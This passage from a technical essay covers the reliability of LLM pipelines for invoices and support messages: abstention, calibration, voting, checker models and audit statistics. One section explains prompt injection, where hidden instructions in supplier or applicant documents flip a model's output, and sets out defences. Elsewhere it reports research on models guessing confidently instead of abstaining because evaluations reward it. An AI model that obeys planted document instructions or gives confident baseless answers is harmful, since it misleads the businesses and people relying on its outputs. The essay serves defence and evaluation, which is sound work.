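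GPT-5.5 chose the right response to 86.8% of the questions but correctly described the state of the evidence on only 38.5%. More than half of the questions lacked a source but were answerable, and the model had to label these "missing" instead of "supported". GPT-5.5 made the right decision about abstaining roughly 87% of the time and was good at detecting conflicts, so most of its mistakes were probably confusions between those two labels, which makes the gap less alarming. A reason code can therefore be wrong even when the decision to abstain is right, and the shop should test the two separately.

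Models seem to recognize ambiguous inputs less often than missing ones. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models planned actions for robots from images and instructions. They abstained 41.3% of the time when the object named in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to several objects. Within the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning again meant less abstention. For the shop, an invoice with two possible due dates may be riskier than one with no due date.

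Whether a model abstains can also depend on the prompt's wording. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) asked seven models to judge pain from a speech transcript that contained no measurable sign of it. Rephrasing the request changed how often models abstained, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B gave confident, baseless answers throughout.

Pushing a model toward caution can easily make it abstain when it should answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) shifted models' internal activity in a direction linked to abstaining. Abstention rose to 88–98% on questions that called for it, but it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on ordinary conversational openers. One model answered a casual greeting by saying there was no earlier conversation.

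Training on contrasting examples works better. Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B partly on pairs of examples with the same question but different evidence, so the right response could be to answer in one case and abstain in the other. Correct abstention rose from 22.6% to 89.1%, and needless abstention fell from 27.2% to 11.2%.

### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models guess because the usual tests reward it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining even when p is 1%. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, so they favor models that guess. The paper's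 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

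A team that ranks models by plain accuracy, as the leaderboards do, can pick the one that makes more silent errors. Suppose model A fills in every due date and gets 97% right, while model B gets 96% right, returns null for 3.5% and gets 0.5% wrong. A is more accurate but makes six times as many silent errors. If a right answer scores 1, a null 0 and a wrong answer −3, A averages 0.88 and B averages 0.945.

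Training can make a model more likely to return null, as the results for Qwen3-Omni-30B show. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, so rewards can change the style of what it generates but can't stop it from generating. The paper describes the mechanism correctly, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because null is also a token or a few tokens that the model can generate.

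*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats the incentive as only one of three explanations for hallucination. The others are a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, and that training on human ratings rewards answers people agree with. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that some questions have no available answer, but argues that hallucinations are still avoidable because a model can abstain.

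The evidence for cause and effect is also incomplete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes, but don't separate them experimentally. Their own experiment shows only that four leading models made fewer errors, but were also less accurate, when they answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. That would have lowered their scores on an ordinary leaderboard.

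### When people disagree

Abstaining isn't the right response to every difficult item. If one clerk files a message under "billing" and a second clerk files it under "returns", both for good reasons, "cannot tell" is no more accurate than either label.

Disagreement among people also limits how well any model can score. Suppose competent clerks all agree on 90% of messages and split 60 to 40 on the other 10%. On the disputed messages, even a perfect model can do no better than choose the majority label, which matches a randomly chosen clerk 60% of the time. Its expected agreement with that clerk is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 96%. A model that scored 99% against one clerk's labels would have learned how that particular clerk tends to label the disputed messages.

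Clearer instructions can remove some of the disagreement, as they did for Nakamura and colleagues, but people have to decide on the rule first, because even a better model can't infer a rule that nobody has set.

If both labels are useful, the schema can allow two so that both teams see the message. People will still disagree about other judgments, such as how angry a customer is, whatever the rule. For these, the shop can have a few people label a test sample, record how many chose each label for each message, and accept any label that a fair share of them chose. Otherwise, it will count reasonable answers as errors. SO-Bench (Feng et al.) acknowledges that some of its items have several correct outputs but only one reference answer.

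### Text written to steer the model

Suppliers, customers and job applicants write the documents that these pipelines read, and some of them would gain from a wrong answer. They can add instructions for the model to return a particular answer, an attack known as prompt injection. People may not see these instructions, which can be written in white on a white page and still reach a model that receives the file's text.

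The attack is possible because the developer's instructions and the document reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give priority to the instructions, but any text in the sequence can still influence the answer. A schema doesn't prevent this because it limits only the answer's form. If a screening tool must return "suitable" or "unsuitable", hidden text in the document that changes one to the other still produces valid output.

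A tight schema limits the damage a hostile input can do. A model that can return only one of five labels can't write a customer's address into its reply, as it could in a free-text field.

Tests with false facts and with pressure in the prompt give some idea of the risk, though neither is the same as a hidden command. In EviBench, where edited product text contradicted other evidence, GPT-5.5 detected conflicts with an F1 score of 96.9%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with 13.2%. Even a good detector needs a second source to compare with, and an invoice often has none. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages, one with the right answer replaced by a plausible wrong one. The models could choose "abstain" in a JSON field, but prompting them to do so didn't reliably protect them. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* found that confident invention was most pronounced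 when the prompt appealed to authority or pressed the model to agree.

The most dependable defences limit what a successful attack can achieve. If code takes the bank account from the supplier file, text on the invoice can't redirect the payment. The pipeline can respond to a "refund" label by opening a case, without sending any money. Code can also compare the text stored in a PDF with what is visible on the rendered page, and set the document aside if they differ. A separate program can look for passages addressed to an AI system, but it will miss some. If that program is a language model, the passages may influence it too.

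The shop can measure the risk by adding steering text to copies of documents with known answers and counting how many answers change. Ordinary accuracy tests won't reveal the problem, since one successful fake among 10,000 invoices changes the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points, however large the payment. Running each document several times and taking a majority vote may not help either, because every run uses the same text. A sender whose first attempt fails can also change the wording and try again.

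## Finding wrong outputs with confidence scores, voting and second models

A wrong label from the allowed list, or a due date copied from the wrong line, usually passes every validation rule. To catch these errors, a pipeline needs another sign that an output may be wrong. Developers mostly use low confidence, disagreement between runs or models, and the lack of a supporting passage in the document. These signs help only if they tend to appear on wrong outputs.

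### Where confidence scores come from

A developer who can see the model's token probabilities can use them as a confidence score, so a label of "billing" with a probability of 0.93 scores 93%. For a value of several tokens, the software multiplies their probabilities. It should use the probabilities from before masking, because removing the disallowed tokens raises the probabilities of those that remain. Written reasoning also distorts the score. After writing a page of argument for "returns", the model will choose "returns" with near certainty, even if the argument was wrong.

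Some vendors don't reveal token probabilities, so developers often ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) compared this method with others on three sets of yes-or-no questions, using nine models. Surprisingly, the stated numbers mostly ranked right answers above wrong ones. But each model used very few different numbers, leaving 1 to 13 possible thresholds. A developer who wants the model to handle the 70% of items it is most confident about may have to choose between 40% and 95%. Token probabilities gave finer scores cheaply. Asking ten questions about each item and combining the answers gave up to 282 score levels, but sometimes made a strong model's ranking worse.

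Another method is to run the same item several times at a temperature above zero and use the share of runs that agree as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. On hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed in 77% of cases. The answer they agreed on was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement was little evidence that an answer was right.

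These models are old, and the questions were much harder than reading an invoice. Agreement between runs was also a better sign of a correct answer on math problems with whole-number answers, probably because repeated runs rarely produce the same wrong number by chance. They would rarely agree on a wrong invoice total by chance either, but they may all copy last month's unpaid balance if it is printed in large type.

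### Calibration

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, so answers with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. The table shows two hypothetical models that give the same scores to the shop's 10,000 daily messages.

| Confidence score | Messages | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,000 | 5,940 | 5,700 |
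| 90% | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 500 |

Calibration isn't enough. The calibrated model gets 92.4% of all messages right, so it would still be calibrated if it gave every message a score of 92.4%, but the shop couldn't use those scores to choose which messages to check. The overconfident model is more useful because its scores still put the messages in a sensible order. The shop can correct the scores by testing the model on messages whose labels people have checked, and then treat a score of 99% as 95%.

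### Accepting some items and passing on the rest

In selective prediction, the pipeline accepts every output with a score above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of items the pipeline handles itself. With the calibrated model, accepting only the top group gives 60% coverage and a 1% error rate. Accepting the top two groups gives 90% coverage and a 4% error rate. The overconfident model has the same coverage, but its error rates are 5% and 10%.

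Results for current models depend heavily on the task. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) and *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) both tested Jev, TypeSafe AI's decision model.

| Task | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers to exam questions | 0.95 | 28.0% | 99.2% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.95 | 38.2% | 86.7% |
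| Rating a reply | 0.95 | 1.7% | 69.3% |
| Labelling texts, median task | 0.90 | 37.6% | 81.5% |
| Labelling texts for empathy | 0.90 | 78% | 38.3% |

Selective prediction worked well enough for a pipeline on the exam answers, although a person would have to handle almost three quarters of the items. It was useless on the empathy task, because Jev was highly confident about most of the texts but hardly more accurate on those texts than on the whole set, where it got 37.1% right. A vendor's general claim that its scores are calibrated therefore doesn't justify a threshold for a new task. Lonkar points out that raising the threshold can never increase coverage and isn't guaranteed to reduce the error rate.

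Extraction can work the same way. *RadAnnotate* (2026) describes a system that marks up findings in radiology reports. Under its strictest settings, the system handled 140 of 255 reports without review. At two minutes per report, this cut the manual work from 510 minutes to 230. The real saving may be smaller, because the reports left for people were the difficult ones and could take longer. For one type of finding, a threshold of 0.74 reduced coverage from 99.6% to 87.4% and raised the share of correct extractions from 90.3% to 94.1%. That is a useful gain, but about 6% of accepted findings were still wrong.

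Low confidence scores seem to be a good way to find inputs that have no right answer. In Cleanlab's *Reliable Zero-Shot Classification with the Trustworthy Language Model*, a tutorial for a scoring product the company sells, GPT-4o sorted legal documents into three types. It labelled a file that contained only image names "legislation", and that file got the lowest score, 0.23. An obvious contract scored 0.97.

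Lonkar also gives a rule for deciding which fields deserve a person's time. Let q be the probability that a field is correct, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that the field is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the field costs (1 − q)L on average and reviewing it costs c + rL, so a review is worthwhile when

q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose reviewing a field costs $1 and leaves 0.1% of fields wrong. If a wrong bank account costs the shop $500, someone should review every account number with less than a 99.7% chance of being right. If a misspelt supplier name costs $5, the threshold is 79.9%. A single threshold for all twelve fields would waste time on names or let too many wrong account numbers through. These thresholds only work if the scores are accurate probabilities, so the shop has to correct an overconfident model's scores first.

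### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee without requiring calibrated scores. Instead of a single label, it returns a set of labels that probably includes the right one. The shop could apply it like this:

1. Set aside 999 messages with known labels that nobody used to build or tune the classifier.
2. For each message, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high result means that the model treated the correct label as unlikely.
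3. Sort the 999 results and take the 950th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For each new message, keep every label whose result is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, keep every label with a probability of at least 30%.

With n known messages and a tolerated miss rate of α, the cutoff is the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(the correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is 5%, so the set includes the correct label at least 95% of the time if the new message comes from the same source as the 999 others. Its result is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the method keeps the correct label in 950 of them. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets will be larger. The pipeline can act when a set has exactly one label and pass the message to a person otherwise.

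The guarantee depends on new messages resembling the old ones. Statisticians call the exact condition exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new messages is equally likely. If the shop starts selling phone contracts, the condition fails, and the software will keep producing sets without warning.

Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over all messages and doesn't apply to the accepted ones alone. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 messages get a single label and all 500 misses are among them. The error rate on the accepted messages is then 6.25%. The error rate could also be much higher for one label, such as technical faults, if lower rates for the other labels offset it.

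Related methods select which outputs people should check. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes one that guarantees error control and also doesn't need calibrated scores. Its tests included two jobs much like the shop's: sorting news articles by political leaning and sorting texts by their stance on climate change. The score was a language model's stated probability. When a person checked an item, their label replaced the model's.

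### What three votes can do

Voting uses several answers to improve the result as well as to find doubtful items. If three models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The majority vote is wrong much more often if all three models make the same mistake on 3% of messages. Each model still has a 5% error rate, so it is wrong on about 2.1% of the other messages. If those errors are independent, about 3.1% of all majority votes are wrong. The table shows both cases for 10,000 messages.

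| | Independent errors | Same mistake on 3% of messages |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 500 wrong | 500 wrong |
| Majority of three | 73 wrong | 312 wrong |
| Accept only if all three agree | 1 wrong, 1,425 sent to a clerk | 300 wrong, 588 sent to a clerk |

The bottom row shows why a low rate of disagreement can mislead. When the models make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, so the clerk gets fewer messages and the system appears to work better, but it lets through 300 errors instead of one.

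### How often models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and one from 349. In the 71-model collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing three mediocre models with three excellent ones will reduce errors, but the errors that remain may overlap more.

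A later test measured what this does to a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes. For k models it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The models' errors were correlated (φ = 0.391), which made nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Together they got 72.0% of 1,000 items right, and the best single model got 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare.

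Kohli deliberately included many items that people dispute, so the 9.1% is probably too high for a typical inbox. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. In a second task with clear answers, the panel scored 92.7% and the best model 95.5%.

The accuracy of a vote is limited by how often every model fails at once, which average correlation doesn't show. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 15 models that were current in mid-2026 were all wrong on about 3% of questions in each of two mixed tests, close to the figure assumed in the table. A group of 67 models all failed on 5.2% of math problems. No rule for choosing among the models' answers can be right on those questions. Some of the failures may come from wrong answer keys, and the estimates rest on few cases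 (17 for the math problems).

The same thing happens with conventional software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from one specification. In 1984 they ran every version on a million test cases. Each version succeeded on more than 99% of them, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. The students had worked separately, yet more than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Some parts of a problem are easier to get wrong than others, and the same is presumably true of some invoices.

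Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent errors predicts, not that they are worthless. Their paper also mentions a cautious use of two programs on part of Sweden's railways, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The shop could similarly hold any payment on which two extractions differ, without trying to decide which is right.

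Models that work differently may share fewer mistakes than models that only come from different companies. One model could read the page image while another reads the text, or a classifier trained on the shop's own messages could vote alongside a prompted model. The shop would still have to measure how often the models make the same mistakes on items with known answers, because using different methods doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

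### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when errors are close to independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes.

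The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even then. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. Software repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by reaching a lead of k votes is

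pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right with probability p = 0.999 and an answer needs a lead of k = 3 votes to win, voting picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in a million steps is around 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

It also threw away any reply that exceeded 750 tokens or didn't follow the required format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that the model's reasoning sometimes became confused and circular, and that malformed replies often came from the same confusion. Replies of up to about 700 tokens were wrong roughly once in 1,000 times, and longer ones about once in 10. Such replies were too rare to change the overall error rate much, but they tended to fall on the same steps. When a tolerant parser repaired malformed replies instead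 of discarding them, more steps had two wrong votes in a row. A format error can therefore be evidence that the content is wrong too, and both repair code and constrained decoding remove that evidence.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Every step had exactly one right answer under the strategy, the prompt contained everything needed to find it, and code could compare the replies exactly. The errors were mostly random, and in two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. Because the right answers were known, the researchers could measure the error rate and choose the required lead in votes before they paid for the full run. One step still took 18 rounds of voting.

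The formula's main condition, that the right answer is the most likely one on each item, often fails for ambiguous text. High average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the shop files missing refunds under "billing", but the model labels these messages "returns" 80% of the time. With p = 0.2 and a required lead of three votes, voting cuts the chance of the right label from 20% to 1.5%, because it makes the model's most frequent answer even more likely to win.

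If 500 of the day's messages are like this and the model is 99% accurate on the other 9,500, a single run gets about 495 wrong, 400 from the first group and 95 from the second. Voting removes nearly all of the 95 random errors but raises the 400 systematic ones to 492, so the total barely changes. Defining "billing" more clearly in the prompt would prevent far more errors.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to break up such patterns. Kohli found that this barely changed the number of independent votes, but all nine models in that test received the same new wording. Giving each voter a different wording might work better.

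Invoices also need some changes to the method. Software should count votes for each field separately, because two runs that differ on one field out of twelve would otherwise count as complete disagreement. A length limit would need to allow for the number of lines on the invoice, or the system would discard good replies for long invoices. The software also has to standardize variants such as "Hartley Kitchens" and "Hartley Kitchens Ltd" before it counts the votes.

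### A second model as checker

A checker receives the document and the first model's output, and accepts or rejects the output. It can catch random slips and some errors that no rule covers, such as an order number taken from an earlier order. It can also reject correct output, and because most output is correct, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a checker flags 70% of the day's 580 faulty invoices and 5% of the 9,420 good ones. It catches 406 errors and raises 471 false alarms, so fewer than half of the invoices that reach the clerk are faulty. The checker accepts the other 174 faulty invoices.

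The choice of checker affects both which wrong answers get through and which right answers get rejected. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader passed wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. This made weaker models look better than they were, especially those from the same company as the grader. The grader also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake. A cheap model that checks an expensive one will therefore tend to reject some of the expensive model's correct answers.

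Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of shared mistakes is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose both models' error rates are 10% and ρ is 0.36. The two models then make the same mistake on 4.2% of false claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving the checker's error rate reduces it to 2.9%. In this example, using a more accurate checker helps more than using one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's, although the gain will be smaller if better models also share more errors.

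Using a checker from a different company isn't enough to make its approval trustworthy. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge the claims from the models' internal activity. Probes on models from different families were less correlated than probes on models from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but they shared mistakes on almost as many of the false claims (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another type of probe, shared mistakes were slightly more common across families than within them (8.9% versus 8.4%). These percentages don't transfer directly to checking an extraction, which is harder than judging fixed claims.

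Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared mistakes even when the right answers aren't known. The shop could ask a model separately whether a customer still has the kettle and whether the customer no longer has it. If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. In the tests, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in the models' written answers. It missed the rest because the models' answers were consistent. For example, a model might answer "yes" to the false claim and "no" to the true one, which looks the same as a correct pair of answers.

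It may be safer to have the second model do the extraction without seeing the first result, and let code compare the two. The second model then can't accept a value just because it looks plausible. The shop should also avoid rerunning the first model until the checker approves, because that loop stops as soon as the first model makes a mistake that the checker shares, much as an ordinary retry loop stops at the first wrong value that fits the schema.

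### Checking the source passage

A pipeline can require the model to copy out the passage that supports each value. Code then searches the document for that passage, ignoring differences in spacing, converts the passage and the value to the same format, and checks that the passage contains the value. This catches invented values and quotations, takes little compute, and doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

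A quotation that appears in the document may still not support the extracted value, for example when the model puts the invoice date in the due-date field. Requiring the quotation to include the printed label helps, because code can then look for "due" or "payable". When the wording is less regular, a second model can be given only the field description and the quotation, and asked whether they match. This is a narrower question than whether the whole extraction is right, and the rest of the page can't affect the answer. But the second model would also miss a line below the quotation such as "revised due date: 4 April", so the quotation needs to include some of the surrounding text.

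Locations on the page are harder to use as a test. Even with the best service in the LlamaIndex benchmark, a pipeline that rejected every value without a precise location would have rejected many correct values. Page numbers are more dependable, but not from every service. Extend Max Context scored 61.7% for giving a correct value with the correct page on documents of up to 10 pages, and zero on documents of more than 50 pages. Zhang and colleagues present these locations mainly as a way for a reviewer to find and correct an error quickly, which is less demanding than automatic rejection.

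The text-recognition program may read a smudged 7 on a scan as a 1. If the model works from that text, its quotation will match even though the amount is wrong, so the second reading has to come from the image. Passage checks also can't find line items that the model left out, because those have no quotation to check.

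## Measuring the error rate and deciding whether to run unattended

Validators, votes and passage checks all reduce the number of wrong records, but they don't measure how many get through. To estimate that, a person has to take a random sample of finished records, work out the right answers and compare. Nobody has to read every record, but any claim that the pipeline is reliable depends on this check.

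### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a clerk checks n randomly chosen invoices and finds no errors. If a share p of all invoices is faulty, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it relies on ln(1 − p) being close to −p when p is small. A sample of 300 invoices with no errors therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the clerk must check about 3,000 invoices and find no errors, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each.

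A good system can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, a sample of 3,000 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. A test that uses a larger sample and allows a few errors is fairer, provided the shop fixes the sample size in advance.

| Errors allowed | Invoices needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
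|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |

Higher error rates take much less work to measure. If the clerk finds 58 faulty invoices in 1,000, the usual 95% interval is 5.8% plus or minus 1.4 points.

The clerk also makes mistakes. If a clerk comparing the model's output with the invoice notices only 80% of the faulty records, the clean sample has to grow from 3,000 invoices to 3,750. It is safer for the clerk to type the twelve fields without seeing the model's answers and for code to compare the two. But at the pooled error rate for typing from a structured form, the clerk would get about 100 of the 3,000 invoices wrong, so a second person has to settle each difference before it counts as the model's error.

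### Easy test sets

The rule of three applies only to the invoices from which the clerk drew the sample. Suppose 90% of the shop's invoices come from regular suppliers and the model gets 0.01% of those wrong, while the other 10% have unfamiliar layouts and the model gets 5% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.51%, or about 51 faulty invoices a day. If the developers test only invoices from regular suppliers, they have a 74% chance of finding no errors in 3,000. If they find none, they would report an error rate below 0.1% when the real rate is 0.51%.

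Test sets often become easy by accident. A team may leave out unreadable scans because nobody can tell what the right answer is, or use only invoices that the accounts department processed without trouble. The simplest way to prevent this is to sample records from the live stream after the pipeline has accepted them and before anyone has sorted them.

### Rare labels

If only about 2% of messages are technical faults, a random sample of 1,000 contains around 20 of them, too few to say how often the model recognizes one. The shop can check more of the messages where it expects to find technical faults, as long as it scales the results back up afterwards. One day's audit of 10,000 messages might look like this:

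| Group | Messages | Checked | Technical faults found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose "technical fault" | 200 | 100 | 90 | 180 |
| Another label, but the text has a word such as "broken" | 800 | 400 | 20 | 40 |
| All other messages | 9,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The shop would estimate that there were 220 technical faults and that the model found 180 of them, or 82%. The last row makes this estimate uncertain. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of its 9,000 messages could be technical faults, which would add another 54 and lower the model's share to 66%. Checking more of the messages that the model labelled "technical fault" wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because the missed faults are among the messages it labelled as something else.

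The scaling also matters because it changes the estimated error rate from 3% to about 0.6%. The clerk found 30 wrong labels among the 1,000 checked messages, and these represent about 60 errors among 10,000 messages.

### Auditing after launch

An audit measures past performance, but the model and its inputs can change afterwards. Rerunning a fixed set of labelled messages each day can reveal a change in the model, but not a change in what customers write. A fresh random sample of messages can reveal both.

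Random sampling tends to find large problems sooner than small ones. Suppose the shop checks 100 random invoices a day, and a supplier with 200 invoices a day changes its template and the model then gets all of them wrong. The day's sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. If the supplier sends only 20 a day, the chance is 18%, and the fault will take five or six days on average to turn up in a sample. Checking the first few invoices with any new layout would find it much sooner.

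*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (Tsymbalov, 2025) describes a company that audits in this way. A small text classifier sorts messages in the company's support chat into about 250 kinds of request, and difficult messages are classed as "unknown" and go to staff. People check some of the classifier's predictions every day. Several people label each message they check, and the label counts only if they agree. The company retrains the classifier as requests change.

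The paper aims to have a language model do this checking. Tsymbalov requires the model to match the labels of highly qualified experts at least as well as the regular checkers do, on every measure. The experts labelled one set of 18,000 items and another of 12,000 for this test. The test is sensible, but it has to be repeated, because if the classifier and the model that audits it both misread a new kind of request, the audit won't detect the error.

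People who audit continuously are also tempted to stop when the numbers look good. An ordinary 95% interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so if the shop recalculates it every day and stops on the first favorable day, the interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that stay valid no matter when the checking stops, and uses cheap model judgments to choose which items people should check.

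### How small errors distort totals

Even if nobody reads the individual labels, a manager probably reads the totals. Suppose 20% of messages are about billing, both in email and in chat. The model misses 5% of the billing messages in email and 15% in chat, where people write less, and makes no other mistakes on this label. With 5,000 messages of each kind, its yes-or-no answer on billing is right 98% of the time. But the dashboard shows 19% for email and 17% for chat, and a significance test gives a p-value of about 0.01. The manager wrongly concludes that email customers have more billing problems. With more messages, the false difference would remain and look even more statistically significant.

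In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often this happens in research. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left or right wing. All the texts already had labels, mostly from people. Eighteen models labelled them again with five to seven prompts per task, which gave 13 million labels.

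The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses a political scientist might have, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the original labels and on the model's labels. They counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if only one regression found a significant difference, or if the two differences were in opposite directions.

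| Labels from | Wrong conclusions overall | False difference, where there was none | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labelling | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

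The overall figure gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. High accuracy helped, but on one task, some setups with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that come from the choice of model, prompt or settings. It can be deliberate: a dishonest researcher picking among the models and prompts in the study could have produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real differences.

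The 31% may overstate the risk. A p-value of 0.049 with one set of labels and 0.051 with the other counts as a wrong conclusion, though almost nothing has changed, and mistakes were most common near that cutoff. The models are also old. But the researchers had removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so a live inbox would be harder. They also report that prompt choices accounted for under 1% of the variation their statistical model explained. That model explained only 15% of the total variation, so this is weak evidence that prompts don't matter.

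With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences was around 10%, compared with 30–38% when human and model labels were mixed without any correction. But a sample of 100 finds few differences of any kind, which is also why random labelling has a low rate of false differences. With 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of conclusions were wrong overall, which was better on average than any method that used a model. Two statistical corrections reduced false differences, one of them to the expected 5%, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did.

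### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a related correction, and it is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average of the model's labels on a large set, then subtract the model's average error, measured on a small set that people have also labelled. With N items in the large set and n in the small one, the estimate is

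θ = (average of f over the N items) − (average of f − Y over the n items)

Here f is the model's label and Y the human one, each written as 1 for "billing" and 0 for anything else. The 95% interval is

θ ± 1.96 · √(s²(f − Y)/n + s²(f)/N)

where s² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. If the model is accurate, f − Y is nearly always 0, its variance is small, and the interval is narrow.

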